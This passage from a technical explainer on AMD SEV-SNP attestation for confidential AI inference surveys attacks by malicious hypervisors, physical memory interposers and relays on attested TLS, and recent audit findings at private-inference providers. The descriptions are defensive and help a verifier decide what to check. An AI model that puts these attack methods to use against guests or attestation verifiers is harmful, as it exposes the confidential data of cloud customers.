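An attacker who controls only the hypervisor can achieve much the same through a different flaw, as *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) demonstrated on a Zen 4 and a Zen 5 processor. The host can forge the protected record from which the secure processor takes a guest's policy and report data. It can then turn on debugging and read or alter a guest that has passed attestation. This again breaks the signature and the commitment. *Staleus* reports that the attack always succeeds, while AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says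 that it depends on precise timing and rates its severity 4.0.

For the 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, AMD fixed Staleus in the same firmware packages as Fabricked, but the Staleus bulletin gives no version number to look for in a report. A server that meets the Fabricked minimum has probably received the whole package, but the verifier can't be certain because a host can update the secure processor's firmware separately from the rest.

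RMPocalypse (2025), an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, threatened the commitment by letting a malicious hypervisor corrupt the table that protects guest memory. AMD has released fixes, according to the server maker MiTAC Computing, which lists the BIOS versions that contain them. An attestation report doesn't contain the BIOS version, so a remote verifier needs to get the corresponding firmware version number from AMD.

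*Mior* (2026), which the group made public in November, shows that a malicious host can again read and modify guest memory and forge valid reports, so a verifier can't rely on the signature or the commitment. In one test, the team gave a malicious guest the measurement of a harmless one. In another, it gained access to a guest's memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS, and needs an attached device such as a graphics card, which an AI server usually has.

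The team tested one Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135. It considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no suitable machines to test. Mior worked even with ciphertext hiding turned on, an optional setting that prevents the host from reading guest memory in encrypted form, so the firm can't protect itself by requiring that setting.

AMD gives 12 August as the date of its secure processor firmware against Mior, and it planned to give server makers the full platform firmware in December. Mior is unrelated to Fabricked, so the firm can't tell from a version that includes the Fabricked fix whether Mior is fixed too. The firm has to raise its minimum firmware version to the one AMD specifies for Mior, and some servers will probably fail that check until their makers distribute the update. Until then, the firm has to decide whether to stop using those servers or trust the host not to attack.

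Skyfall, an attack by researchers from ETH Zurich and Google, lets a malicious hypervisor read data from a guest. The Hacker News reports that the team recovered register contents and a disk-encryption key from a test machine. The attack primarily compromises secrecy and leaves the commitment and signature intact. But an attacker who recovered the private key behind the contract agent's connections could impersonate the agent with its own genuine report, which would break the link between the report and the connection.

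*SKYFALL* identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-40671. AMD's fix is new microcode, also dated 12 August, with platform firmware planned for November. Attestation reports include a microcode version, which the verifier can compare with the fixed version for that processor once it knows it.

A malicious host can use StackWarp to run code inside a guest, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*. This breaks the commitment directly, because the attestation report still describes the launch correctly while the host's code runs beside the approved software. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed the flaw in January 2026, and it affects processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates its severity as low, at 3.2 on the older of two scales, and lists version values for attestation.

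AMD doesn't always express a fix as a firmware version. Its May bulletin on EPYC vulnerabilities (AMD, 2026) lists mitigation bits in a separate column. Google researchers had earlier reported a flaw that could let an attacker load malicious microcode and remove a guest's protection. AMD says a guest can confirm the fix through its attestation report, though some platforms need new firmware first. A verifier with a fixed minimum set at the service's launch will miss most of these changes, so somebody at the firm has to read AMD's bulletins and update the verifier's rules.

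### Physical access to the server

An attacker who can open the server can also make it silently lose writes to its memory, so that a guest continues with old data. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a device built from $159 of parts. Somebody has to visit the server briefly to install the device, and afterwards the attacker controls it through software.

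DDRop can interfere with guests on both AMD and Intel servers with DDR5 memory. On AMD, this threatens the commitment because the guest may not be working with the data it last wrote. DDRop has been shown to forge attestation reports, and so break the signature, only on Intel TDX.

AMD says SEV-SNP was never meant to stop physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) responds to an attack in which researchers read encrypted data through a device on the memory bus, and announces no fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer for an attack that can compromise the secrecy and integrity of a guest. Current firmware does check for memory aliasing when the server starts, however, and the attestation report shows whether that check finished, as Asad and colleagues explain. The report has no field that shows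 whether someone has installed a device between the processor and its memory.

AMD made another exception in August 2026, when it released fixes for an attack it calls out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes the attack, which could let someone with physical access run their own code on the secure processor. That would undermine the signature, because the same processor signs the reports. The fixes cover the 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, and a verifier can recognise them by bit 5 of the report's platform information. On the 7003 series, the fix didn't change the boot loader's version number, so a verifier that compares only that number can't detect it.

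It is reasonable for the firm to accept the exclusion of physical attacks if its concern is a remote intruder or an administrator without access to the data center. But De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access under legal compulsion. Legal compulsion matters particularly to a law firm, because its clients may be in a dispute with the authorities that can compel a cloud provider to cooperate.

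### The right software on the wrong machine

The firm's verifier accepts a report from any genuine AMD processor with acceptable firmware. An attacker who can forge reports on one such server can use it to impersonate the contract agent, and then only has to divert the firm's traffic to it. That server can be in the attacker's own office, so physical security at the operator's cloud provider doesn't prevent the attack.

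Relay attacks exploit a related weakness in attested TLS, which combines an attestation report with the encryption protocol that protects web traffic. The client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection, and that none prevented this. The attack can succeed even when the launch digest and HOST_DATA are correct and the signature is genuine, because the report is not securely bound to the client's connection.

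That result weakens the check on the connection's public key. The check is still necessary, but a hash of the key in REPORT_DATA may not prove which machine will read the firm's contracts.

The vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity and affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. The weakness is in the protocol, not in a particular processor, so new AMD firmware won't remove it, and the firmware versions in an attestation report can't show whether a service is safe from it. An operator that uses Contrast has to follow Edgeless Systems' advisories instead. An IETF working group is using formal verification, a mathematical analysis of the protocol, as it develops standards for attested connections.

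SC Media attributes the problem to the protocol's focus on a server's software rather than its location. The firm can narrow down the possible machines by accepting reports only from certain processors. A report normally identifies the chip that signed it, and Glaze uses that identifier to tell which machine the report describes. If the provider signs with the alternative key that hides the chip, the report identifies the provider instead. The operator could publish a list of its chips, or the firm could insist on a provider it knows. An attacker would then need one of those machines, though this doesn't rule out a relay. The list also becomes harder to manage when a provider often moves guests between servers.

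### What auditors found in live services

Attacks on processors need considerable skill, but recent failures in private inference had simpler causes. Miller reviewed several of these failures in November 2026. Most involve Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware, though the same mistakes would be equally possible with SEV-SNP.

The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. When his results showed a breach or misuse, OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which sells only attested inference. Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the hardware protection. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected machines.

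Customers' prompts were reaching a server that didn't use the protection Phala advertised. Miller believes the hardware would have stopped this exploit if Phala had used it properly. The developer Steve Phillips had already reported similar problems, with production traffic passing through software in bypass mode. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day and sent none after 11 November. Refusing to send a prompt until the report passes every check protects a client only if the report comes from the machine that decrypts the prompt. If a gateway in front of that machine decrypts the prompt first, the client has to check the gateway as well.

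At NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code through the model server's unprotected administrative route, while the signature and the link remained valid. The commitment had correctly identified the software, including the flaw, but it no longer described what was running once the attacker's code started. A more thorough verifier wouldn't have helped, because every field in the report would have matched.

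The third case concerns Venice, which resells inference from NEAR AI and Phala and advertises end-to-end encryption. A researcher who writes as KTibow found that the key for encrypting the model's answer was sent outside the encrypted request, and that Venice's server rewrote that part of each message. An insider or intruder at Venice could substitute another key and read the answers. The commitment and the signature were sound, and the prompt was encrypted on its way to the attested machine, so the flaw exposed only the answers.

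A client can avoid this by putting the key for the answer inside the encrypted request, where a reseller can't change it. The contract agent's connection has a similar requirement because the firm's analysis of a contract is as sensitive as the contract itself. Although the code was public, four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's, missed the flaw.
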